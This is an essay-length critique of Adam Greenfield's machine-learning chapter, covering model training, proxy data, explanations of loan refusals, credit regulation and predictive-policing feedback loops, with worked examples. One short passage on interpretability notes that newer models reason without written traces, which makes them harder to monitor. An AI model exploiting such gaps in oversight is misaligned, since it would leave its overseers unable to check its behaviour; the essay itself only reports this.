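# Adam Greenfield's chapter on machine learning in Radical Technologies (2017)

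## The book, the chapter and how a model is trained

*Radical Technologies: The Design of Everyday Life* is a critical survey of digital technology by the American writer Adam Greenfield. The left-wing publisher Verso released it in June 2017. The book's eighth chapter is about machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from recorded examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand.

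Greenfield was head of information architecture (the structure and navigation of large websites) at the Tokyo office of the web consultancy Razorfish, and led design direction for user interfaces at Nokia from 2008 to 2010. After that he wrote mostly about cities, for a time as a fellow of LSE Cities, the urban research centre at the London School of Economics.

The book was originally about cities. Scott Ludlam writes in *radical technologies*, a review for the Australian magazine the *Monthly*, that Greenfield's editor pushed him to widen the scope, and that the result was meant as a "manual". In each chapter, Greenfield takes one technology, explains how it works and asks who benefits. He uses "radical" in its old sense, for things that reach the root of how people live, rather than as praise.

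Chapter 8, "Machine learning: The algorithmic production of knowledge", follows a chapter on machines that take over tasks, "Automation: The annihilation of work", and precedes one on machines that take over judgement, "Artificial intelligence: The eclipse of human discretion". The order makes sense because a machine needs something to judge by before anyone can hand it a judgement, and a trained model provides that.

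Greenfield described his method on 27 July 2017 at a public conversation in London, Virtual Futures' *Radical Technologies* (2017). He called himself "kind of an empiricist". He said readers should take nothing on faith from either vendors with money in a technology or prophets of doom, and should look at what happened when actual communities used it. He admitted that there were not many deployments of such new technologies to look at.

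It's a good rule, but he doesn't always keep it. In the same conversation he predicted that algorithmic systems would fairly soon make expressive works for their own pleasure, or for something indistinguishable from pleasure. He also declared that capital captures every promising technology "every single fucking time". Neither claim describes a deployment. To his credit, he also said that he probably held some beliefs that contrary evidence would only harden. Still, it's fair to apply the rule to his own claims about trained models by looking at places where somebody used one.

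### How training works

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite series of exact instructions that turns an input into an output. A programmer who knows the rule can write the instructions directly, but for many jobs nobody knows the rule well enough to write it down. *What is machine learning* (2017), an explainer from the same summer as Greenfield's book, describes the alternative, which is to observe a system in practice and then emulate its behaviour with mathematics. The most widely used version is supervised learning, in which every recorded example comes with the right answer, which engineers call the label.

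Suppose a fire department wants to predict how many minutes an engine will take to reach a call. The designer picks two inputs: the distance in miles, and the traffic, scored 0 for light and 1 for heavy. The label is the number of minutes in the dispatch log. A stack of such logged runs is the training data. The designer also picks the form of the prediction:

predicted minutes = (*w*₁ × distance) + (*w*₂ × traffic)

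The two *w*'s are weights, numbers that set how much each input counts. The model is just these two numbers, used in that equation. Nobody knows good values yet, so both start at 1.

The computer takes a logged run of 2 miles in heavy traffic, which took 7 minutes. The model predicts (1 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 3 minutes, which is 4 minutes too low. The computer then adds to each weight one tenth of the error multiplied by that weight's input. The distance weight goes up by 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8, and the traffic weight by 0.1 × 4 × 1 = 0.4. With the new weights, 1.8 and 1.4, the model predicts 5 minutes for the same run, which halves the error. The computer then moves on to the next run.

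| Logged run | Minutes in log | Prediction | Error | Distance weight after | Traffic weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles, heavy traffic | 7 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| 1 mile, light traffic | 2 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.82 | 1.40 |
| 1 mile, heavy traffic | 5 | 3.22 | 1.78 | 2.00 | 1.58 |

The run in light traffic doesn't change the traffic weight, because its traffic input is 0 and the run contains no information about jams. After many more passes through the same three runs, the weights settle at 2 and 3. The predicted time is then two minutes a mile, plus three minutes if the traffic is heavy.

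The designer then tests the model on a run it was not trained on. Suppose the run was 3 miles in heavy traffic and took 10 minutes, according to the log. If the model predicts 9, it is off by one minute. The test uses an unseen run because a model with enough weights can reproduce its training data perfectly and still fail on new cases.

Larger systems add to this but keep the same basic loop. For a yes-or-no question, the designer converts the sum into a probability and sets a cut-off. A neural network consists of layers of these weighted sums, each passed through a nonlinear function (one whose graph is not a straight line). It may have billions of weights, and at that size nobody can work out the rule by looking at them. Greenfield's complaint about opacity starts from this problem.

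Nobody wrote the rule "two minutes a mile, plus three for heavy traffic". The designer chose the inputs, the label, the shape of the equation and the measure of error, and arithmetic produced the two and the three. Greenfield made a stronger claim to Mathew Lawrence in *Emerging Technology*, an interview for the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank. He said that AlphaGo, the program with which DeepMind beat a champion at the board game Go, and its successors were "designing their own core logics", so that human intelligence no longer crafted the tools. That is about half right. No engineer set AlphaGo's weights by hand, but people chose winning at Go as the goal and designed the procedure that adjusted the weights. Those choices still shape the program, though they are harder to see than a written rule would be.

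Suppose, for example, that the designer leaves traffic out. The best single weight for the three runs (the one with the smallest total squared error) is then 3.5 minutes a mile. The model predicts 3.5 minutes for every one-mile run, though the logged runs took 2 minutes on a clear street and 5 on a jammed one. A department that relied on this model would believe its congested districts were better covered than they are, and its quiet ones worse, even though no line of the code mentions any neighbourhood.

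### Knowledge as something made

Greenfield tells a real story very like this one in the book's second chapter, *The internet of things*. In studies from 1973 to 1975, the New York City-RAND Institute used response times to work out where the city's fire stations should go. The analysts measured when a company arrived at a fire, but what matters is when it starts fighting the fire. They also refused to account for traffic. The department then closed companies in some of the most fire-prone parts of the city and opened stations in low-density neighbourhoods, which were disproportionately wealthy and white. Greenfield holds the closures directly responsible for the burning of much of the South Bronx and large tracts of Manhattan and Brooklyn.

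RAND's work was operations research (the statistical planning of large organisations), not machine learning, but a trained model can go wrong in the same way. Arrival time is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for one that nobody measured. Testing a model on unseen cases won't reveal a bad proxy, because those cases come from the same log. If an engine reaches a tower block in four minutes and the crew needs six more to get water to the twentieth floor, the log records four minutes, and a model that predicts four is scored as correct.

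The phrase "algorithmic production of knowledge" is best understood by comparison with a factory, rather than through the usual picture of software finding patterns already present in the data. Somebody decides what to record, somebody else decides how to label it, a computer extracts a pattern, and an institution treats the result as a fact about the world. An inference (a conclusion about a person or place that a system draws from data) therefore reflects the earlier decisions, usually with no sign that anyone made them. The reviewer for Public Seminar reports Greenfield's worry that the "pernicious systemic bias" of public institutions will get into machine-learning systems this way and stay there. Police records are an obvious way for it to get in, and an official-looking score makes the result hard to dispute.

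Greenfield lays the philosophical groundwork in chapter 2, where he criticizes the "smart city", the idea of running a town with sensors and software. His main example is a statement by the technology company Siemens, which looked forward to autonomous systems with "perfect knowledge of users' habits and energy consumption". He calls the outlook behind it an "unreconstructed logical positivism", by which he means the belief that the world is perfectly knowable and that a technical system can encode the world's contents and their relations without bias or distortion. He uses the term loosely, since the logical positivists were mainly concerned with which statements have meaning.

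Against this he argues that sensors record only what they can detect and, following the architect Laura Kurgan, that people measure what is easy and cheap to measure. Raising or lowering an air-quality monitor by a few metres changes the pollution figure. Pollsters know how much the wording of a question affects the answers. People who know they will be judged by a number change what they do to improve it. Planners use proxies, measuring the "pace" of urban life by walking speed and "innovation" by the number of patent applications. Greenfield rejects the argument by IBM executives that "the data is the data", because someone with interests has always decided how to collect it. He ends the chapter by listing the training of machine-learning algorithms among the purposes of this data collection, so he makes the link to chapter 8 himself.

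He also denies that a city's problems have single correct solutions, but he misuses a technical term in doing so. Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal when no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Greenfield writes that a system as complex as a city can have no such outcomes, and he told Lawrence that this is because not everybody can get everything they want. But an outcome can be Pareto-optimal without giving everybody everything they want. If two districts share one fire engine, putting it in either district is Pareto-optimal, because moving it would help one and hurt the other. The problem is that cities have many Pareto-optimal outcomes, and the criterion gives no basis for choosing among them.

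His argument is stronger when put that way. Somebody has to choose, and if software allocates the engine, the choice belongs to whoever set the software's goal. Greenfield therefore claims in chapter 2 that writing an algorithm to guide the distribution of civic resources is "an inherently political act", and he carries this claim into everything he says about machine learning. He adds that he could find nothing in the smart-city literature to suggest that such algorithms or their designers would be accountable to voters.

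Training makes political choices harder to see. A councillor can ask whoever wrote a formula for siting fire stations why it leaves out traffic, but no one writes a trained model's weights in that way. People make the political choices earlier, when they decide which log to train on, which label to use and what goal to set, so a critic has to look there.

The fire-station story proves less than Greenfield's telling suggests. By his own account, RAND's final recommendations gave way to factions inside the Fire Department and to outside groups that its leaders wanted to placate. He concedes that nobody can know whether a less biased model, or a less political use of the same findings, would have turned out better. The case involved both bad modelling choices and political meddling, and we can't tell from it how much of the damage each caused.

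Greenfield's argument against perfect knowledge works against the Siemens brochure, but it does little to refute the more modest claim that a model only has to do better than the official it replaces. Only evidence from particular deployments can settle that claim, and he sometimes writes as though it were settled already. In a passage that readers have saved on Goodreads' *Radical Technologies Quotes*, he says vendors promise that decision algorithms will displace human subjectivity and bias, and that "in every instance" the promise fails. That is a broad claim, given that he told an audience the month after publication how few deployments he had to go on.

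### Reception

Reviewers mostly liked the book, and most of them shared its politics. Boing Boing, in *An important, lyrical, critical book about the future of "Smart Cities"* (2017), quoted Steven Poole's verdict in the *Guardian*, "a landmark primer and spur to more informed and effective opposition". Ludlam bought extra copies to give to friends. His one reservation was that Greenfield stops short of fully realised artificial intelligence, though he saw that this was because Greenfield had chosen to analyse the present and avoid science fiction.

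The most useful assessment of the book's technical side is Armando Fox's October 2017 review, also titled *Radical Technologies*. Fox is a computer scientist who was friendly to Greenfield and had helped organise a conference that invited him to speak in 2009. He called the book "an informed tour de force" but said that the author's voice sometimes "crosses over into the overtly polemical". He didn't dispute the point about data, and wrote in his own summary that bias begins with the decision about what to collect and how to classify it.

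Public Seminar's reviewer was more critical, and thought the explanations of cryptocurrency were too long. The reviewer found the book strongest on concrete harms, such as the labour conditions behind smartphones, and weakest on "the human". Greenfield says of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, that its search through possible moves isn't anything like intelligence. The reviewer objected that he doesn't explain why a machine's being unlike a person should count against it.

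Greenfield had heard this complaint from others, and he told Lawrence that it was fair. He conceded more at Virtual Futures, where he said that he had once looked for something only humans do and had come away thinking that very little is distinctively human. If so, he can't object to a trained model simply because it isn't a person. He has to show that it misjudges people, or that nobody is held responsible when it does.

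## A loan refusal that nobody can explain

Greenfield's clearest attempt to show that nobody is held responsible is a bank loan example from the interview with Lawrence. In the past, he said, a loan officer could explain a refusal by saying "He looked shifty" or that the paperwork didn't check out. The officer was accountable for the decision, and the bank had procedures for reversing a bad one. Now a neural network makes the decision, and it may turn someone down for filling in the form in block capitals if that habit correlates with poor repayment. The applicant will never learn the reason, and the bank can't be sure of it either.

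Greenfield concludes from this that the justification for a decision is "irretrievable" from the network, that the applicant has no review or appeal, and that the call for algorithmic accountability, though "correct and well-meaning", is "misguided". He presents these conclusions in a couple of paragraphs as if they were one thought, but a reader could accept the first and still reject the other two.

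The comparison is also lopsided, because Greenfield compares an idealised loan officer with a machine used by a careless bank. He concedes that loan officers were accountable only "in principle", and not often in fact. He doesn't name the bank or describe a real refusal, although he told the audience at Virtual Futures to judge technologies by their actual deployments.

### What a network hides

The claim about lost reasons is mostly right, if a reason is something a person could state and dispute. The bank has every weight in the model and could print out all the arithmetic behind a refusal, but the printout wouldn't contain anything a banker would recognise as a reason.

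A single unit of a network can show the problem. Suppose the unit adds 1 for block capitals and 1 for less than a year at the current address, then subtracts 1, and passes on the result only if it is positive. The unit has no effect on an applicant with just one of these traits, but counts against an applicant with both. Removing either trait would have prevented this, so we can't single out one as the cause. A real network has thousands of such units feeding into one another.

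People often illustrate this kind of opacity with a story about tanks, which James Bridle's *New Dark Age* (2018) tells at length. The US Army takes a hundred photographs of tanks hidden in a forest and a hundred of the forest alone, and trains a network on half of each set. The network sorts the other half perfectly but does no better than chance in the field. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on a sunny morning and the empty ones on a cloudy afternoon, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

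Bridle calls the story "probably apocryphal". In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen looked for its source and found only versions that contradict each other. In some the network responds to the angle of the shadows, in others to the way a lab developed the film, and in one the army is trying to tell American tanks from Russian ones. Branwen's best guess is that the story began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

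Even as fiction, the story supports Greenfield less well than it seems to, because somebody always works out what went wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues produced a similar failure in a real experiment in 2016, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also describes. They deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by detecting snow. They then showed people explanations from LIME, a tool that alters parts of an input, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. Almost everyone who saw the explanations spotted the snow.

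A bank could check for block capitals in much the same way, by submitting the same application twice, once in capitals and once in ordinary writing, and comparing the scores. Greenfield says that capitals "evidently" correlate with repayment, so somebody must have measured it. The claim that "you'll never, ever know" is therefore too strong, although someone first has to suspect the capitals, and a correlation that nobody thinks to look for may go unnoticed for years.

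Researchers in a field called interpretability have also tried to understand networks by studying their internal workings. Here Greenfield's pessimism holds up better. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. That has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, a method Anthropic uses for monitoring but doesn't yet trust as a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

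Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to check from outside. In 2017 Greenfield predicted that such systems would soon be too sophisticated for anyone to force them to "offer up their secrets". That was a decent forecast for the largest models. But Lindsey is writing about language models, whereas a bank deciding on a loan typically works from a few dozen facts about the applicant.

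In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that nobody should use an opaque model for decisions like this. When the data are a table of meaningful facts, Rudin argues, a model that people can read is usually about as accurate as one they can't. Explanations added afterwards are a poor substitute, because an explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the applicant can't tell which kind of case theirs is.

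Rudin's group tried this on lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest asking teams to build a black box that predicted loan repayment and then explain it. The group instead submitted a model that needed no separate explanation and was about as accurate as the black boxes. This is the strongest reply to Greenfield's example, because it means the bank chose to use an opaque model. The reply is weaker if the bank feeds in a scanned image of the handwritten form, since Rudin's claim about accuracy is mainly about data in tables.

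### One refusal, several explanations

Suppose a lender does use a model that people can read. Its three inputs are income and debt, both in thousands of pounds, and whether the applicant wrote in block capitals (1 for yes, 0 for no).

score = (2 × income) − (3 × debt) − (6 × capitals)

The bank lends if the score is at least 42. An applicant who earns £30,000, owes £6,000 and writes in capitals scores 60 − 18 − 6 = 36, so the bank refuses the loan.

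Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a way to explain such refusals in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The lender tells the applicant what change in the facts would have produced a different decision. This works for a neural network too, because the lender only has to run the model on altered applications and doesn't have to understand its weights. For this applicant there are at least three such changes:

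| Application | Income | Debt | Capitals | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 60 | −18 | −6 | 36 | Refuse |
| Income of £33,000 | 66 | −18 | −6 | 42 | Lend |
| Debt of £4,000 | 60 | −12 | −6 | 42 | Lend |
| Ordinary writing | 60 | −18 | 0 | 42 | Lend |

All three explanations are true, so someone has to choose which one to give the applicant. Wachter and co-authors look for the smallest change, and suggest measuring each one against how much that input usually varies. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and debts by £2,000, the extra £3,000 of income is 0.3 of a typical variation and the £2,000 of debt is a whole one, so the income change is smaller. Someone also has to decide how big a change it is to stop writing in capitals, and there is no obvious answer. The lender could then truthfully tell the applicant to earn more, and never mention the capitals. Wachter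 and co-authors recommend giving several counterfactuals, which helps, but someone still has to choose them.

American regulators suggest another method, comparing the applicant's points on each input with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 62 points for income, −18 for debt and −1 for capitals, because one in six of them wrote in capitals. The applicant is 2 points behind on income, level on debt and 5 behind on capitals, so the main reason for the refusal is now the use of capitals.

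So two sensible methods give different answers about a model that can be written on one line. Greenfield blames this kind of uncertainty on neural networks, but some of it comes from asking for a single reason when several factors together produced the refusal.

Even with all the explanations, the applicant wouldn't know why writing in capitals should lower the score by six points. Presumably, past borrowers who wrote in capitals repaid less often. That is a cause of the refusal but a weak justification for it. Worse, if people who grew up with a different alphabet are more likely to write in capitals, then capitals are partly a proxy for foreign origin, and nobody could tell that from the table. I think this should bother Greenfield more than the size of the network.

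### Whether the applicant can appeal

An appeal doesn't require the reasons for the first decision. When a student disputes an exam mark, a second examiner can mark the script again without consulting the first. A bank could likewise have a person review a refused application without knowing how the network reached its decision. If the bank offers no such review, that is because of its policy, not the mathematics.

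A fresh look would also help with another of Greenfield's complaints. According to Public Seminar's *We Can Remember It for You Wholesale* (2017), he thinks algorithms can't make allowances for someone's class, race, identity or circumstances. A person reading a letter about a year spent nursing a dying parent can take that year into account, even if the model has no input for it.

Opacity does make an appeal harder, because applicants who don't know what counted against them don't know what to dispute. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has dealt with part of this problem since 1976 by requiring American lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, or to tell applicants how to get them. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, adds that a lender must disclose the actual reason even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, and gives "age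 of automobile" as an example. The same rule would cover block capitals, and lenders whose models are too complicated to explain are not exempt.

Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice*, a consumer guide updated in October 2026, explains that if a credit report influenced a refusal, the lender's notice should name the agency that supplied the report. The borrower then has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute errors in it. But neither the right to reasons nor the right to correct the file entitles the borrower to a second decision, so Greenfield is more accurate about appeals than about explanations.

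The protection is also uneven. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) says that when a lender uses someone's rental history, the borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained it. Colorado is going further than most. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that from 1 January banks there must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

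European law has also had to deal with secrecy, an obstacle that Greenfield's example leaves out. He borrows the phrase "black box" from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whose book *The Black Box Society* (2015) is largely about companies that hide their methods behind locked systems, confidentiality rules and deliberate obfuscation. A secret formula may be as simple as the three-input model above, and the lender could explain it in a minute if it wanted to. A court can overcome secrecy by ordering disclosure, but disclosing a model's billion weights would not make them readable.

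The EU Court of Justice ruled on secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated the customer a poor risk. The court held that such customers are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, but the court said it might be enough to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

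In many cases where a machine alone makes an important decision about someone, the EU's data protection regulation also gives that person the right to contest it and to have a human intervene. So in Europe at least, the applicant in Greenfield's example could often challenge the refusal, though the reviewer might only glance at the score and agree.

### Who answers for the model

Greenfield calls accountability misguided because he takes it to mean revealing how the system works. But people usually hold institutions to account for what they do, and that doesn't require a complete explanation of their tools. Doctors used general anaesthetics for generations without knowing quite how they worked, and were still responsible for their patients. Similarly, a regulator can fine a bank for refusing loans to the wrong people without examining the model's weights.

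Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein go further in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), arguing that, with the right rules in place, discrimination is easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person. An auditor can run 10,000 old applications through a model, change one detail in each and run them again. Nobody can do that with a loan officer, who would remember the first interview and may not know their own motives. Greenfield's example of an old-fashioned reason, "He looked shifty", does explain a refusal, but he doesn't seem to notice that it is a bad reason and could easily be a cover for prejudice.

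The argument depends heavily on the condition "with the right rules in place". Auditors need access to the model, the training data and a record of what the designers set the model to predict, and a bank may not have kept these or may refuse to share them. Changing one detail can also miss a proxy, because deleting an applicant's race does little if other records carry the same information. According to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can work this way. So auditors also have to compare refusals and repayments across whole groups.

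*The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning* (Lo, 2022) describes a common criticism that people in power can use a model's opacity to justify a biased result. A bank manager who says that the computer decided is doing this. That is a good reason to distrust the manager, but it would be strange to give up on accountability because of it.

Oversight in 2026 is patchy. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. State regulators have begun to tell banks how examiners may assess these systems, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint by the campaign group Better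 Markets about guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of national banks. The group says the guidance does not address the fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons. Regulators and banks could close these gaps with the technology they already have.

Greenfield partly accepts this elsewhere in the same interview. In the version edited for the *Independent*, Lawrence's *Adam Greenfield on emerging technology*, he urges the left to learn how code and networks work so that it can contest them, because otherwise "it's black boxes all the way down". That advice makes little sense if the boxes can't be opened and nobody can be held accountable for them. In the book passage that readers saved on Goodreads, he blames the failure of decision algorithms on their capture by "existing concentrations of power". That explains the refused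 applicant's position better than the mathematics of neural networks does, since the bank decides which model to use, what to disclose and whether anyone will hear an appeal.

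## Software that tells police where to patrol

Greenfield's other main charge is that a model trained on an institution's records will repeat the institution's prejudices. Unlike his loan example, this doesn't require a neural network, since even a short equation could do it. Predictive policing, the use of statistical forecasts to choose where police patrol or whom they watch, is a good test of the charge, at least when the forecasts are used to choose places.

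The book discusses predictive policing software. A polemical review published by Centro Machiavelli, an Italian think tank, digresses into Covid tests, but it credits Greenfield with the point that predictive policing is path-dependent, meaning that past decisions continue to shape it. Greenfield (2018) set out the argument step by step in *Shuck the Police*, about half a year after the book came out. The essay reviews *The Rise of Big Data Policing* by the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, and much of the reasoning is Ferguson's, though Greenfield plainly agrees with it.

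Arrest records are a poor proxy for crime because police choose whom to arrest. Greenfield writes that white, black and Latino Americans smoke marijuana at similar rates, but police charge them with possession at very different rates. Software trained on arrest records sends officers back to the places where they made arrests before. They make more arrests there, which are added to the records. People who commit the same offences in a district with few patrols never enter the database. Vendors reply that their systems don't use race, but addresses can stand in for it, much as rent records can in lending.

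A record can also be wrong without anybody being prejudiced. In the book's introduction, Greenfield describes a bag-snatching in Paris that is recorded on the street where somebody reported it. A map made from those records will show a theft on a street where nobody stole anything. If victims tend to go to the same café or police post for help, its street will become a hotspot on the map, and software that works in blocks 500 feet across will send a patrol to the wrong block.

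### How PredPol drew its boxes

PredPol was the best known of these products. It grew out of research by the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, the mathematician George Mohler and others at the University of California, Los Angeles. The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology, explains that a police department set up an automatic feed of its crime reports and chose which crimes it wanted forecast. The software used the type, location, date and time of each past crime. It marked 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map for each shift, and the company advised officers to spend their free time during the shift in them. Some officers drove to the boxes to do their paperwork.

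As Wang (2017), in *This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops*, notes, the equations came from the study of earthquake aftershocks. An earthquake makes another one nearby more likely for a while. Burglary is a bit like this, since a burglar who has done well on one street often comes back. For each box, the model adds up a background rate and a temporary increase from every recent crime:

expected burglaries per day = *μ* + the sum, over past burglaries, of *k* × *e*^(−days since / *d*)

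Here *μ* is the box's background rate, *k* is the increase just after a burglary, and *d* sets how quickly the increase fades. With *k* at 0.02 and *d* at 10 days, the increase from one burglary is 0.02 on the day, about 0.007 after ten days and 0.001 after thirty. These values are invented, but they are enough to show how two boxes compete for a patrol:

| Box | Background rate | Recent burglaries | Expected per day now | Expected per day in 30 days, if nothing more happens |
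|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 0.01 | One yesterday, one three days ago | 0.043 | 0.012 |
| Busy street | 0.03 | None | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The software ranks the boxes and puts the top ones on the map. The quiet street ranks higher today, but in a month the busy street will rank higher again because of its background rate. That rate comes from years of records (eleven years in Santa Cruz, California, one of the pilot cities), so a long history of uneven policing would do most of its harm through that rate.

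PredPol's forecast comes from a trained model, in that a computer sets *μ*, *k* and *d* from recorded crimes, but the model is ordinary statistics and not a neural network. Anybody with the crime reports can see why a box is on the map. Machine Learning Times describes a box in Los Angeles where three vehicle burglaries and two property burglaries had occurred in the past six months, and those five reports more or less explain why it was there. Greenfield's comment to Lawrence about irretrievable justifications therefore doesn't apply to PredPol.

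Secrecy often kept the public from seeing any of this. In Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, a lawyer for the sheriff's office refused to confirm that it used the software. Commercial rivalry is a weak excuse for such secrecy. For *Infrastructure shortcuts*, Marciniak interviewed staff at five predictive policing companies, and one developer said that the firm could publish its algorithm without fearing for its market position. The hard part of the business was the "plumbing" that connects the software to police databases.

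Greenfield's point about data matters more here because PredPol's model was close to the readable kind that Cynthia Rudin recommends, and reading it still wouldn't help a neighbourhood whose records were already skewed.

### Whether a bad start corrects itself

Greenfield describes a feedback loop in which acting on a prediction changes the data that later predictions use. The chapter omits details that determine whether the loop does harm, and simple arithmetic can show what they are.

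Suppose two districts, Northside and Southside, each have 100 offences a year. For some historical reason, 60% of patrols go to Northside and 40% to Southside. Assume for now that patrols find crime but don't prevent it.

If police record only the offences patrols come across, and that number is proportional to the number of patrols, they record 60 offences in Northside and 40 in Southside. Next year's patrols are allocated in proportion to these records, so the split is 60:40 again. The mistake doesn't grow, but new data can never correct it, because the data depend on where patrols are sent.

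Commanders might instead send every patrol to the district with the higher count. Then Northside gets all of them next year, Southside's count drops to zero, and the records seem to show that the commanders were right.

If residents report half of all offences, whether or not a patrol is nearby, each district has 50 reports. Of the other 50 offences in each district, patrols find 60% in Northside, which is 30, and 40% in Southside, which is 20. The totals are 80 and 70, so the next year's patrols are split about 53:47. The gap between the two patrol shares shrinks to a third of its size every year.

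| Year | Records come only from patrols | All patrols go to the higher count | Residents report half of offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60:40 | 60:40 | 60:40 |
| 2 | 60:40 | 100:0 | 53:47 |
| 3 | 60:40 | 100:0 | 51:49 |
| 4 | 60:40 | 100:0 | 50:50 |

So the loop can preserve an old bias, make it much worse or slowly remove it, depending mainly on who reports the crime. Even reports from residents can leave some bias. If Northside's residents report 60% of offences and Southside's only 40%, the split settles at about 55:45 wherever it starts, even though the two districts have the same amount of crime.

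Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler, Scott Neville and colleagues gave a general mathematical model of the system in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). They modelled it as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day the department draws a ball and sends its patrol to the matching district. If the patrol finds a crime, the department puts the ball back with another of the same colour. When the two districts have equal crime, the mix settles at a ratio that depends on the starting balls and early luck. When one district has even slightly more crime, that district eventually gets nearly all the patrols.

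Suppose patrols are split 50:50 between Northside, which has 110 offences, and Southside, which has 100, and all recorded offences come from patrols. The ratio of Northside's patrols to Southside's then grows by 10% a year. The split is 52:48 after one year and 72:28 after ten, although the difference in crime never justifies more than 52:48. This is worse than what Greenfield describes, because it happens even if nobody was prejudiced at the start.

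Ensign and co-authors also found a remedy, which is to give less weight to offences found where police were more likely to be patrolling. In the 60:40 example, dividing each count by the district's share of patrols gives 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 and 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100, the true figure for both districts. The correction needs some patrols in every district, because once the split reaches 100:0, police find no offences in Southside and there is no count to correct.

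Patrols may also deter crime. A well-patrolled district would then have fewer crimes to record, and the software would send officers elsewhere, counteracting the loop. Wang complains that PredPol's promoters never settled what they were trying to achieve. They cited both burglars caught in the act and falls in burglary as proof that the software worked.

### What the studies found

The best-known evidence for the loop is a simulation of Oakland, California, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police department's record of drug crimes for 2010. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national survey with a synthetic population of the city. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across races and spread over most of Oakland, but police had made most of their drug arrests in a few poor and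 largely non-white areas. The algorithm sent simulated patrols back to those areas. Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols found 20% more crime wherever they went, the forecasts for those areas rose further.

This fairly demonstrates what the algorithm does with drug records, but no police officer in Oakland ever followed these maps. Drug police also mostly go after street dealing rather than drug use, and dealing may be more concentrated. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that the company advised clients not to forecast drug crimes, because officers have too much discretion over them.

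PredPol did better in the real trials that Mohler, Short, Malinowski and colleagues reported in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015). Each day, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a map of boxes to patrol. The maps were randomly assigned to come from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, and the officers weren't told which. Across these trials and tests of forecasts in Kent, England, the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. With an average amount of patrol time, Los Angeles patrols of the algorithm's boxes cut crime by about 7.4%, while patrols of the analysts' boxes had no clear effect.

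The boxes contained a small share of crime in absolute terms. The Living Library's *Predictive policing* puts it at 6% in Los Angeles, against 3% for the analysts, and 8.5% of street crime in Kent, against 5%. Benbouzid (2016) argues that PredPol owed its success more to marketing than to its forecasts. Founders of the company co-wrote the trial study. Wang wrote in 2017 that no disinterested party had confirmed PredPol's claims, and that the company charged half price to departments that agreed to supply testimonials.

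Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler then returned to the Los Angeles trial in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). They compared the ethnicity of people arrested on days when officers used the algorithm's maps and on days when they used the analysts' maps, and found no significant difference. Officers made more arrests inside the algorithm's boxes, but no more than expected given the extra crime there.

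That is evidence against the software having made Los Angeles police more biased, but it doesn't show whether they were biased already. The analysts and the algorithm used the same police records, so any skew in the records would affect both maps. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop. It switched between methods from day to day, so an arrest made on an algorithm day also went into the records used for the next analyst's map.

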